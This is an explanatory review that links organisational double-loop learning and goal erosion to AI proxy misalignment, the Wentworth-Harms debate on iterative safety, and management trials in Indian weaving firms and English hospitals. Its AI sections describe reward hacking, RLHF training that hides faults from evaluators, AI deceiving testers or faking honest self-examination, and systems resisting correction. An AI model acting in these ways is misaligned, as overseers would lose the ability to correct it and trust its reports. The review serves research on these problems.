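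Reviews of the wider literature are cautious too. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, include double-loop learning among the more powerful kinds of organisational change, but find that organisations have great difficulty judging from experience whether one way of seeing their situation is better than another. They have few observations to learn from, and people can interpret the same events in several ways. When a policy fails, its supporters tend to conclude that the organisation did not pursue it vigorously enough. New leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did. Whether a company keeps a goal may therefore depend more on whether the goal's supporters are still in charge than on whether the goal is a good one.

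In a survey of the field in the 1990s, Argyris and Schön found two groups of writers who largely ignored each other's questions. Those who advised companies assumed that learning was desirable and paid little attention to why sensible advice fails in practice. Academic sceptics studied the obstacles but tended to treat them as impossible to change. The gap seems to have lasted. HCL Review's *Revitalizing Double-Loop Learning*, an article for practitioners, concludes that the idea is widely cited but has had a "surprisingly superficial impact" on both management and research.

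Part of the reason may be that double-loop learning is hard to measure. A researcher has to establish which values governed the organisation's behaviour before and after the change, show that people changed those values through inquiry, and check that the change lasted after they left. Argyris and Schön accept that their category has "fuzzy edges".

Numerical targets are much easier to study. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* used field data from one company and found that its targets depended on its previous targets and on how far performance had differed from them. Earlier studies in controlled settings had found the same. Other researchers have studied whether missing their targets leads firms to change their behaviour, but *Rationalizing Organizational Change* warns that they had not tested this explanation against rivals such as rational choice,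 and so may have confirmed it in cases where it was false. Researchers have therefore learned most about how companies adjust the level of a target, which is the change least likely to help a company that is measuring the wrong thing.

### Is it a label applied afterwards?

A sceptic could say that double-loop learning explains nothing, because people use the term only once they know how things turned out. When a company replaces its goal, consultants call the change double-loop learning if the company prospers and a loss of focus if it goes bankrupt.

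Argyris and Schön's definition of double-loop learning does not require a good result, so it avoids the crudest form of this objection. They write that the new values "may not be judged to be desirable", and that people have to assess each change on its merits. They also oppose renaming bad learning "pseudo-learning", because people tend to add such qualifiers only after the event. They argue that double-loop learning is the only way for an organisation to address whether its goals are desirable, but that the organisation may still reach the wrong answer.

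The objection is stronger when it concerns what counts as a goal. In *The Royal Navy and Organizational Learning* (2019), Geoffrey Sloan used double-loop learning to explain how a Royal Navy unit developed new anti-submarine tactics between 1942 and 1945. Sloan treats this as a change in the navy's norms, policies and objectives. But the navy wanted to protect convoys throughout the war, so one could equally call it single-loop learning, in which the goal stayed the same and the tactics improved. Similarly, if the video company replaces watch time with worthwhile viewing because satisfied viewers keep their subscriptions, it has changed the recommender's goal but kept its own goal of making money.

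Whether a change is single-loop or double-loop depends on which goal the observer has in mind. The distinction is still useful if the researcher names the goal in advance. In a fair test, the researcher would record the goal before each review, along with an outside measure of what the people concerned want. They would then count how often reviews changed the goal, and check whether the outside measure improved more afterwards than in similar organisations that kept their goal. Without that comparison, they could easily credit the new goal with an improvement caused by a change in the market. Levitt and March call this kind of mistake superstitious learning.

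### When reviews lower the goal

A company can revise its goals at every review and still make them steadily worse through goal erosion, the gradual lowering of a standard towards the organisation's current performance. A short calculation shows how this goes unnoticed.

Suppose a company scores its service out of 100 and sets a goal of 100. Staff feel pressure to improve when performance is well below the goal, but relax as they get close to it, so performance settles 5 points short, at 95. At each review, managers decide to be realistic and move the goal 20% of the way towards performance:

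G′ = G − 0.2(G − P)

Suppose an organisation sets its goal using Cyert and March's equation, with a weight of 0.8 on the old goal, 0.2 on performance and zero on comparable firms. If the goal is 100 and performance is 95, the goal falls by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, to 99. Staff then feel slightly less pressure, and performance settles at 94. The gap is again 5 points, so the next review lowers the goal by another point.

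| Reviews completed | Goal | Performance | Reported gap | Gap from the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 85 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 80 | 75 | 5 | 25 |

With quarterly reviews, this takes five years. The reported gap never exceeds 5 points, so a manager who looks only at the latest report always sees a company close to its goal. NASA drifted in a similar way before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers reviewed repeated damage to a critical seal and accepted it.

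The decline continues only if performance falls when the goal does. If performance stayed at 95 whatever the goal was, the goal would approach 95 and stop there. Managers who know their staff would work equally well under a lower target therefore have less to fear from setting a realistic one.

Comparison with other companies can also stop the decline if those companies maintain their standards. Suppose managers give a weight of 0.7 to the old goal, 0.2 to performance and 0.1 to the scores of comparable companies, which all stay at 100. The goal falls at first but levels off at 90. If the other companies' scores decline in step with the goal, it again falls by a full point at every review. A whole industry can drift like this while each company stays close to the average. A simpler safeguard is to print the original goal beside the current one in every report.

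Levitt and March also point out that a target that adapts very quickly is always close to current performance, so whether the organisation meets it is almost a matter of chance. Managers may then drop a sound practice because they narrowly missed the target, or keep a useless one because they narrowly met it.

The same rule can also raise a goal. If viewers always watched 5 minutes more than the video company's target, 20 reviews would raise the target from 44 minutes to 64. Managers would probably see this as growing ambition, but it could be worse for viewers than letting the target fall.

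Goal erosion and double-loop learning can be hard to tell apart by their results. Argyris and Schön count it as learning when an organisation's members decide to lower expectations after weighing one goal against another, but not when they simply become careless and its norms decay. The minutes of a review that erodes a goal might describe just such a decision. If managers would not have lowered the goal had they been meeting it, they were probably responding to the company's performance and had learned nothing new about what its customers need.

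### Applying the distinction to AI training

The distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning applies to RLHF, the method of training a model on human preferences. The algorithm does something like single-loop learning when it adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. Developers come closer to double-loop learning when they notice that the reward favours flattering answers and change the judges' instructions. Some writers add a third loop, in which people question how they set goals. For RLHF, this might mean asking who chose the judges and whose values they represent.

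In *Measuring the Machine*, a University of Sydney doctoral thesis, Johnson (2026) uses triple-loop learning to examine the value assumptions in RLHF and in RLAIF, a variant in which an AI model supplies the judgements. Johnson criticises developers for combining very different human preferences into a single number, such as InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3. A high win rate does not show which people preferred the answers or what they disagreed about.

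The thesis also includes data on models' values, but it does not test whether developers who question their goals choose better ones. During an internship at Google Research, Johnson developed a benchmark that compares a model's answers to questions from the World Values Survey with those of people in different countries. On a question about having homosexuals as neighbours, the answers of Google's PaLM model were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam, and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands. A developer who had never chosen that position might want to know how the model acquired it. But Johnson also found that small changes in a question's wording could produce very different answers, so a single result may be weak evidence of a model's values. The benchmark is also deliberately descriptive, and does not specify which country's answers, if any, a model should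 match.

Johnson's applied cases concern value drift in GPT-3 and the use of AI in real estate. Neither compares development teams that reviewed their goals with teams that did not, so the loops remain an analogy for AI training. The analogy still helps to locate the problem, since the second loop depends on the developer's staff. They may face the same difficulties as the employees who knew about Product X, particularly if the person who chose the reward also decides whether to change it.

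## Models and arguments about correcting an AI's goal by trial and error

Even if an AI developer's staff had none of the defensive habits that Argyris described, and would gladly replace a bad reward as soon as they recognised it, they would still have to recognise it in time. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used a mathematical model to work out when an AI with an incomplete goal does harm, and what a person would need to correct the goal along the way.

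### A proxy that works at first

In the model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute makes the person better off. Resources are limited, so past a certain point an AI can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The person cannot list everything they value, so they give the AI a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes. The AI then raises its score on the proxy for as long as it can.

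Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The designers' true utility is the sum,

U = A + B + C + D

and the users' limited attention means that the squares can total at most 100:

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is very hard. The designers therefore train the recommender only on revenue and engagement quality. Suppose it starts out strong on diversity and well-being, as a simple chronological feed might, and then shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement quality.

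| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A team that reviews only the proxy sees it rise from 6 to 10 to 14.1 and reports steady progress, while utility rises slightly and then falls well below where it started. If the team had set a target of 14, the control error, e = r − y, would shrink at every review.

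A careful pilot study would not have caught this. If the team had measured all four attributes during the first stage, it would have found that the proxy and utility rose together, and might reasonably have concluded that the proxy was sound, which was true for that stage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of the limited resource, here 1 divided by twice the attribute's current value. At the start, the sensitivity is 0.17 for A and B but only 0.08 for C and D, so the proxy covers the two attributes most worth improving. As the recommender succeeds in raising the proxy, the sensitivity of A and B falls and that of C and D rises. All four are at 0.1 by the middle stage, and after that the proxy is wrong because C and D, which it omits, have the higher sensitivity.

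Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the damage can be much worse than in this example. If a fixed proxy leaves out at least one attribute and rises with each attribute it covers, optimising it will eventually push utility below any given level, provided that two conditions hold. The first is that for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the recommender example, no attribute can fall below zero, which is why utility stops falling at 14.1.

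The first condition does real work, as a smaller example shows. Let two attributes x and y share a budget, so that x + y cannot exceed 0, and let the AI maximise x alone. If utility is simply x + y, the AI can raise x forever and lower y to match, and utility stays at 0. The set of good states has no edge, the condition fails, and the incomplete proxy does no harm. Now suppose that utility has diminishing returns:

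U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

Each further unit of x adds less utility than the last, while each further unit taken from y reduces utility by twice as much as the one before. Utility is −2 when x is 0, about −8 when x is 3, and about −1,024 when x is 10. Many things that people value have diminishing returns, so the condition is plausible, but it is an assumption about what people want.

The theorem also describes where optimisation ends up, so an AI that stops early may still do a lot of good, as the recommender does up to the middle stage. The penalty for drift in RLHF is one way of stopping early. But the designers need to know when to stop, and they can't learn this from the proxy.

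### What a person needs in order to correct the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person step in at regular intervals to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the AI off. Each time, the person chooses the J attributes with the highest sensitivity and scores them with their own true utility function, treating the omitted attributes as fixed at their current values. Under certain conditions, this guarantees that utility rises during every interval. The result is the clearest formal support for the idea that an improvement cycle can keep an AI's goal in line with what a person wants.

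The result requires the person to see the full state of the world at every interval, including the attributes that the proxy omits, and to know which attributes matter most at that point. For the recommender, this means tracking community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely challenging to measure. The result therefore addresses the case where the person knows what they value but cannot tell the AI all of it. It does not explain how a team that measures only the proxy would discover that the proxy omits something important.

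The person must also review the AI often enough that it stays in the neighbourhood of the current state where the same attributes remain the most important, because the guarantee holds only there. If the AI works twice as fast, the reviews must be twice as frequent. If the recommender reaches the middle stage after six months and the end after twelve, a person who measures utility monthly can stop it close to the peak of 20, while annual measurements would show 18.8 one year and 14.1 the next, and miss the peak.

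The AI must let the person change its proxy or shut it down. It must also be efficient, lowering an omitted attribute only when a gain in the proxy requires it. Without that assumption, the AI could destroy a huge amount of content diversity for a trivial gain in revenue before the first review. The best outcome the person could then guarantee would be gaining nothing, by switching the AI off immediately.

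Even when all these conditions hold, the process can stall before it reaches the best outcome. The guarantee no longer holds when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied. Suppose the recommender starts at (3, 3, 3, 8.5), where utility is 17.5. A, B and C are equally sensitive, and the proxy can include only two of them. Whichever two the designers pick, the AI may take resources from the third instead of from well-being, which has resources to spare.

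Another safeguard is to forbid the AI from changing anything outside the proxy. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but it may be small. At (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) the budget is already used up, so a recommender that had to leave diversity and well-being alone could do almost nothing. Combining this safeguard with regular updates works better. The AI trades only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, holding the others fixed, and then a new pair is chosen. Trading A against C leads to (5, 3, 5, 6.4), with a utility of 19.4, and trading B against D then leads to (5, 5, 5, 5), with the maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this procedure reaches an optimal state in general, though they admit that both the safeguard and the updates are hard to implement.

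*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a practical method of this kind. A designer writes a proxy reward and trains an AI on it, and a person compares the AI's behaviour with that of a reference system. The method uses these comparisons to change the reward only where it scored bad steps too highly, then repeats the process. This could save designers a lot of guesswork, but it depends on the person preferring the better behaviour.

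### Proxies that are only slightly wrong

A developer who tries to avoid the theorem by including every attribute in the proxy may still end up with one that fails. Neth (2026) criticised the model by arguing that such a proxy could still be simpler than what people value. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up this suggestion and found that these proxies can fail because they may weigh the attributes against each other wrongly.

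In the recommender example, if the designers include all four attributes but give revenue ten times the weight of each of the others, the AI settles at about 9.85 for revenue and 0.99 for each of the others. Utility is then 12.8, which is worse than the 14.1 they got by ignoring diversity and well-being. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues proved in general that a proxy that values every attribute can drive utility down to a given level if and only if some efficient state has utility that low. For the recommender, the worst efficient state puts everything into a single attribute and has a utility of 10.

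Cross and colleagues also considered proxies that are right about almost every situation. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains collide. The AI's values match theirs for the first three settings, but it values the collision at 1, so it chooses the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and an error about one of them could be enough to cause the same result. Average accuracy is poor protection against a powerful optimiser, because the optimiser searches for the highest-scoring setting, whereas a developer who tests the AI's values on random settings would probably never find the error.

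Cross and colleagues show that, for any imperfect test of a continuous world, there is a catastrophic proxy that passes. They build it by adding a thin spike of value at the worst possible state. They concede that this proxy is not particularly natural and that they have not shown that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how often training produces each kind of error.

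Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied an error that ordinary training might well produce. People often choose things because of what they lead to, but an AI that learns from those choices may conclude that people value the things themselves. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may pick them over ice cream to be healthy, and the AI may conclude that they enjoy vegetables.

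The example has three states. In the common state, the AI gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can go on to the goal, where it gets a large reward M before returning to the common state. If M is 100 and ε is 1 in 100, the best policy averages a reward of 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, because people are pleased to see the AI get there. Under the proxy, staying in that state forever averages 5 per step, while completing the circuit averages only about 1. The AI therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

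More feedback of the same kind would not help. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a step partly by where it leads, while the training method assumes that they judge only the step itself. Under these conditions, the researchers prove, the method can learn the wrong reward even with unlimited data. A developer who collected new comparisons every month would become more certain of the same mistake. To correct it, someone would have to question the assumption about how people choose.

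For example, a hypothetical AI therapist might treat obsessive compulsive disorder as human therapists do, by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. If the AI learns that a minute of resistance is good in itself, it may keep asking for a minute and never cure anyone, since a cured patient would leave. A responsible company would notice and fix this, but the AI might then treat another intermediate step as the goal, which would need its own fix. Marklund and colleagues would prefer a principled solution over a series of fixes. Each fix would look like a successful improvement cycle because it removes a real fault, but the developer would still be training the AI on a reward that doesn't separate means from ends.

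In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers asked how much a designer would have to tell an AI about their preferences to make a fixed goal safe. They studied goals that score only outcomes, and an AI that is very good at achieving them. In simplified notation, their lower bound is

bits needed ≥ k / a

Here a is the probability that a highly capable AI could bring about the most achievable single outcome. The factor k is large when safe outcomes are rare among all possible ones. Both matter because the designer has to identify safe outcomes and provide alternatives in case the AI cannot achieve the first choice. For an AI that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

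The bound relies on the strong assumption that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. In practice, people's preferences for different outcomes are related, and AI systems routinely generalise from examples. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes, but they still treat different groups as unrelated. The bound is therefore evidence that the difficulty is real, but it doesn't show how large it is.

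The same paper offers some support for limited optimisation. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, even a designer who can convey very little information can find a proxy that does better than an untrained system, provided the AI does not optimise it too hard. They also point out that designers can usually patch any particular fault in a reward once someone has found it. Their theorem covers goals that a designer fixes in advance, and they expect an AI to do better if the designer keeps updating the goal in response to what it does. They leave open whether, and under what conditions, such updating would avert catastrophe.

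### Wentworth's case against iteration

To update a goal, people have to notice that something is wrong. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argued that with advanced AI they often won't. The essay accepts that most engineering works by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. It argues that if this is enough to make AI safe, humanity will probably survive, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it isn't enough. Even if that is good advice, it doesn't show that such cases are common. Evidence for that has to come from the particular ways iteration might fail. Wentworth mentions two familiar ones, a sudden jump in AI abilities and an AI that deliberately deceives its testers, but mostly discusses three that require neither.

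People may train an AI in a way that hides its problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers can fix the errors or make the software fail silently, and the dashboard looks the same either way. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because people who reward answers that look good to them also reward answers whose faults they overlook. This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone and isn't very capable. Similarly, at the newspaper that Argyris advised, the harder errors ended up hidden inside the new financial system.

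People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly and the plans spread around the world, but nobody thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing the generator would not have prompted the question. An AI could suggest questions, but people would need to be able to judge them. A medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder could not easily tell which of two advisers was right if one said the powder would explode and the other said it gave visions of distant places.

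Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but caused harm over decades. No laboratory test of an engine would have revealed the problem. The example also gives some support to trial and error, since people did eventually discover the harm and ban the product. But they did so with medical evidence from outside the process of improving engines, and only after a great many people had been exposed.

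The third difficulty is that some goals cannot be measured. Wentworth relies here on a passage from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages, see which ones work and improve them. But Christiano argues that helping Bob work out whether a vote for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants "can't be done by trial and error", because no result shows whether Bob decided well. Bob's satisfaction doesn't show it either, since a skilled persuader could produce that too. Data still help, but only someone who already understands the problem can interpret them.

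Christiano expects people to notice bad proxies and improve them for a while. As AI systems take on more of the economy, he expects this work to become too complicated for human reasoning and to need its own trial and error. That second process also has to aim at something measurable. For example, a company might replace watch time with viewers' ratings, then judge the change by whether complaints fall. Ashby's homeostat had the same problem, because it had no way to test whether its own limits were right.

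Christiano's argument leaves a gap, since people who realise that their proxies are bad might simply stop using them. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, suggests five reasons why they might not:

- Competitors who keep using the proxy would overtake anyone who stopped.
- Powerful people who profit from the proxy would resist regulation.
- It might be unclear whether things were getting worse, because most of the available measures would be improving.
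- Society might come to depend on the AI systems.
- The systems themselves might resist correction.

Clarke illustrates the first reason with a police chief who realises that a predictive algorithm is unfair. Replacing it might raise the department's reported crime rate, which would damage the chief's career. The chief controls the algorithm but not the measure by which others judge the department. Clarke thinks that the first three reasons explain delay, and that the last two explain how a bad goal could become permanent.

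This passage describes what failure would look like if it happened. But in a comment under the original essay, Christiano's median forecast was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Is failure certain, or only likely?

Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, agrees with Wentworth that an attempt to build a safe superintelligence by careful iteration would probably fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can already know that it would. Harms imagines an AI of roughly human ability that is imperfectly corrigible, meaning that it mostly lets people correct it or switch it off, and asks whether a very cautious team could gradually make it fully corrigible. The team monitors the AI, reads its reasoning, studies its internal workings and sets traps for it.

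Harms considers each of Wentworth's difficulties and finds none decisive. The team might notice a jump in abilities and pause. An AI trained to report its own flaws would spend effort looking for them. Harms thinks the most serious problem is not knowing exactly what corrigibility is, but corrigibility may be a simpler target than human values as a whole. If the AI helped to define it, the team could have other systems paraphrase the AI's arguments to remove any persuasive wording, and then ask sceptical philosophers to examine them.

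Harms also makes a rough estimate. Suppose the chance of disaster is 25% from jumps in ability, 50% from deception and hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about the goal. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms describes these numbers as thinking out loud, and the 11% chance of success depends heavily on the assumption that the three dangers are independent. The chance could be as high as 30% if the dangers tended to occur together, or zero if they tended to occur separately. A team that is confused about its goal is probably also worse at spotting deception, which would raise the chance of success above 11% on these figures, but only because the dangers would overlap more.

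In the comments, Wentworth objected to the claim that the AI would look for its own flaws. Training can reward an AI for text that sounds like honest self-examination, but it does not directly reward the self-examination itself, and faking it may be easier. Current models already invent explanations for how they reached an answer, as people do.

Harms replied with an analogy. A teacher who rewards a student for correct algebra answers cannot see whether the student understands. The student might be cheating or reading the teacher's face. But the teacher can check for devices, leave the room, set harder problems and ask for an essay on the principles, and each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding. Harms accepts that an AI that knows about the tests is harder to judge, but thinks a team could make it believe that nobody was watching.

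Wentworth rejected this way of reasoning. People who cannot measure what they care about often measure something easier and treat the result as weak evidence. Wentworth argued that they usually misunderstand how the two are related so badly that it is "a coinflip" whether they even update in the right direction, and that they would do better to ignore the easier measure. Harms had also asked whether many fields make progress despite such problems. Wentworth replied that they mostly do not, because successful fields avoid these problems, for example by selling to customers who can recognise a bad product, while the others stall or only appear to progress.

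This is close to Deming's reason for interviewing people who did not buy a product. It also suggests that the market is likely to correct the AI faults that users notice. A programmer soon notices that code doesn't run and can switch to a competitor, but a viewer who has slowly come to hold false beliefs may be entirely satisfied and so have no reason to switch.

Other critics of Wentworth's essay argued that iteration works by degrees rather than simply working or failing, and that the same is true of RLHF, which fixes some problems and hides others. If safety requires a certain level of success, a partial improvement could be enough to reach it. Wentworth replied that this is unlikely, because companies will fix the problems that their customers and engineers can see whether or not safety researchers help, and it would be a strange coincidence if a little more of the same effort were just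 enough. This reply depends on Wentworth's view that iteration almost certainly falls far short. Someone who is unsure how much is needed has more reason to value a partial improvement.

### Which disagreements could be tested

Experiments can measure how many faults training fixes and how many it hides. Suppose researchers plant 100 faults in a system, of which human evaluators can see 60, and then train it on the evaluators' feedback until they see only 5. Training may have repaired 55 faults and left 45. Or it may have repaired 25 and made another 30 harder to see, leaving 75. The evaluators would report 5 faults in either case, but the researchers know where they planted the faults and can count those that remain. Repeating the experiment with systems of different abilities would show whether hiding becomes more common as AI improves. Experiments that measure overoptimisation already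 use a similar design, with a more trustworthy score that is kept out of training.

Researchers can also test whether an AI's account of its own reasoning is true. They could give it a hint that changes its answer, ask how it reached the answer, and see whether it mentions the hint. One comment in the exchange between Harms and Wentworth pointed out that researchers can also run crude checks for deception on an AI's internal workings. Harms's position would be stronger if an AI that reported honestly in training also reported honestly about causes the training had never covered, while Wentworth's would be stronger if the reports only became more convincing.

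Wentworth's remark about a coin flip can also be tested in fields where the true outcome eventually becomes known. Researchers could collect cases in which people relied on an easy measure and later learned the result they cared about, then count how often the two moved in the same direction. They would have to choose the cases before looking at the results, because famous failures are easier to remember than proxies that worked. People should ignore the measures if they were right only about half the time. If they were right 80% of the time, they would be worth using cautiously, though not necessarily for training an AI, because of Goodhart's law.

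Tests like these depend on someone knowing the right answer, which limits how far their results apply. Researchers can imitate the problem of supervising a more capable AI by using evaluators who know less than the researchers do, but they cannot plant a fault that they could not recognise themselves, and those are the faults that worry Wentworth most. An experiment also could not settle what Bob would want from his vote if he understood everything relevant to it, because someone has to decide what counts as a good answer before anyone can measure whether an AI is helping him find it.

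## Trials and reviews of improvement cycles

Researchers can test improvement cycles more directly in hospitals and factories, where they can count deaths, infections or metres of cloth and compare organisations that run cycles with those that don't. But to detect a goal failure, they also have to measure something other than the target.

### Weaving firms in India

The strongest evidence that cycles raise performance comes from a randomised trial in textile firms near Mumbai. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013) gave some plants several months of free consulting and found that productivity in the first year was 17% higher in those plants than in comparison plants.

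According to an earlier draft by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010), the consultancy Accenture telephoned 66 makers of woven cotton cloth, and 17 agreed to take part. These were family businesses with about 270 employees each and 28 plants in total. The researchers randomly assigned 11 firms to the treatment group and 6 to the control group. Consultants spent a month in selected plants in both groups and recommended changes. In the treatment plants, they stayed for another four months to help managers carry out the changes.

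The consultants worked from a list of 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as servicing machines before they break and meeting daily to discuss efficiency. Several of these practices together make up an improvement cycle. Before the trial, 93% of the treatment plants already recorded quality defects, but none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them. The consultants added these later steps of the cycle.

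*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the treatment plants adopted a further 38% of the listed practices and the control plants a further 12%. Output rose by 9.4% relative to the control firms, because looms broke down less often and less cloth went to waste. Productivity rose by more than output because the plants also held less stock and needed fewer people to mend faulty cloth. The researchers estimated that annual profits per plant roughly doubled, rising by about $325,000.

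The trial included only seventeen firms, all volunteers, but they did not differ measurably from the 49 firms that stayed out. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the results merely reflect better firms adopting better practices. The trial gives an organisation that knows its goal good reason to measure its work and act on the results.

The researchers returned in 2017, about nine years after the consulting began. The treatment plants had used 25% of the practices before the trial and 60% in 2011, and now used 46%. The control plants had gone from 28% to 40% and then down to 32%. The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but added a few others, so they lost only 40% of their original gain. After adjusting for the plants' starting points, Bloom and colleagues found a gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups, about the same as in 2011.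 The changes had lasted better than they expected, and much better than the general view at one leading consultancy that such changes last about three years.

The practices that make up a cycle did not all last equally well. These are the shares of plants in the treatment firms that used some of them:

| Practice | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record defects by type | 25% | 85% | 95% |
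| Monitor defects every day | 30% | 100% | 50% |
| Analyse defects and plan action | 5% | 70% | 30% |
| Record machine downtime | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Analyse downtime at least fortnightly and act on it | 5% | 65% | 60% |

Most plants kept the whole cycle for machine downtime. Nearly all kept recording defects, but fewer than a third still analysed the records and planned what to do. An inspector who saw only the records might think the cycle was still running.

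In the plants where the consultants had worked, Bloom and colleagues found no sign of the continuous improvement process that some management writers associate with Toyota and expect a good measurement system to start. All of these plants improved between 2008 and 2011 and then declined. More than half of the practices they dropped were lost when a new plant manager arrived.

Performance seems to have held up better than the practices did. By 2017, the treatment firms had 51% more looms per worker than expected from the control firms. Bloom and colleagues estimated that this represented a 35% gain in output per worker, based on the relationship between the two measures in a wider survey of textile firms. They lacked the budget to measure output directly again, so the 35% is less certain than the original 17%.

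### Could the Indian trial have found a wrong goal?

The researchers chose the 38 practices in advance and paid for the consulting, partly because firms that contributed might have asked for help with marketing or finance instead. This made the treatment the same for every firm, but it also meant the consultants would not spend time on whether a firm was making the right cloth for the right customers.

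The trial measured productivity and profit separately from the list of practices, so it could have shown that the practices wasted the owners' money. It was less able to show that the owners' goals were wrong for anyone else. For example, Bloom and colleagues estimated that the treatment firms employed about 23% fewer people than they otherwise would have, though the estimate was not statistically significant. If the estimate is right, some of the people who used to mend faulty cloth may not have considered the changes an improvement.

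One of the treatment firms was closing when the researchers returned. Its owner had died, and his widow was selling the site. Mumbai had grown around the factory, and the land was worth more for housing than for weaving. Weaving cloth there had become the wrong goal for an owner who cared only about money, but managers could have followed all 38 practices without noticing this.

There is one hint that better cycles led managers to look further. By 2017, treatment firms had adopted more marketing practices than control firms, including regular analysis of their markets, products and prices. The consultants had not covered marketing, so the managers seem to have extended the habit of using data on their own. This analysis is close to the market research Deming wanted in his wheel. But the researchers scored only whether firms did the analysis, and did not report whether any firm changed its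 products as a result.

### Collaboratives in low- and middle-income countries

Hospitals often test changes in PDSA cycles as part of a collaborative, in which teams from several sites work on the same problem and meet to compare results. *The effectiveness of the quality improvement collaborative strategy* (Garcia-Elorrio, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) combined 29 studies from 12 low- and middle-income countries, most of them in Africa.

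Collaboratives on their own had little effect on patients' health, with a median gain of less than 2 percentage points. Those that also trained health workers seemed to do far better, with median gains of between 52 and 63 points for what health workers did and 112 points for some measures of patients' health.

A gain can exceed 100 points because Garcia-Elorrio and colleagues compared percentage changes for measures with no fixed maximum. If a measure improves by 120% with a collaborative and by 10% without one, the gain is 110 points. The 112-point figure probably comes from only two comparisons, since it is halfway between the lowest result (96) and the highest (127).

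Most of the studies followed the same facilities over time without a control group. Garcia-Elorrio and colleagues rated the evidence as generally low or very low quality, and treated the large gains as a reason to run better studies. In *How and under what circumstances do quality improvement collaboratives lead to better outcomes?*, Zamboni, Baker and colleagues (2020) give several reasons why research on collaboratives may overstate their benefits. Many researchers rely on data that the teams report about themselves, and many draw conclusions only from the sites that finished the programme.

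In one of the 29 studies, on HIV care in Côte d'Ivoire, the share of patient files that were complete rose by 45 percentage points for antiretroviral treatment and by 77 for preventing mother-to-child transmission. The dropout rate from treatment improved by only 3 points, with a standard error of 9, so it may not have improved at all. Complete files can help a clinic notice that patients have stopped coming, but a team that aimed only for complete files would have reported a great success even if no more patients had stayed in treatment.

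Zamboni and colleagues define a collaborative as a group of teams working on a given topic, with experts who tell them what the best practice is. The teams then work out how to follow it in their own clinics. They might discover that a recommended practice is impossible there, but nobody asks them whether it is the right one.

### Three trials in English hospitals

In *Did a quality improvement collaborative make stroke care better?*, Power, Tyrrell and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 24 hospitals in England either to join a collaborative or to wait a year. The collaborative aimed to help hospitals carry out nine steps of stroke care more reliably. The national stroke audit already used all nine to assess hospitals.

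The researchers grouped the steps into one set for the first hours and another for rehabilitation, and counted a patient's care as complete only if staff had carried out every step in the set. Among the 18 hospitals with usable data, the share of patients who received complete early care rose from 20% to 42% in the collaborative and from 24% to 38% in the control group. Complete rehabilitation care rose from 27% to 46% in the collaborative and from 22% to 33% in the control group. After adjustment, the collaborative's advantage was about 11% for each set. Without a control group, the hospitals would have credited the collaborative with the whole rise, although the control hospitals improved by more than half as much.

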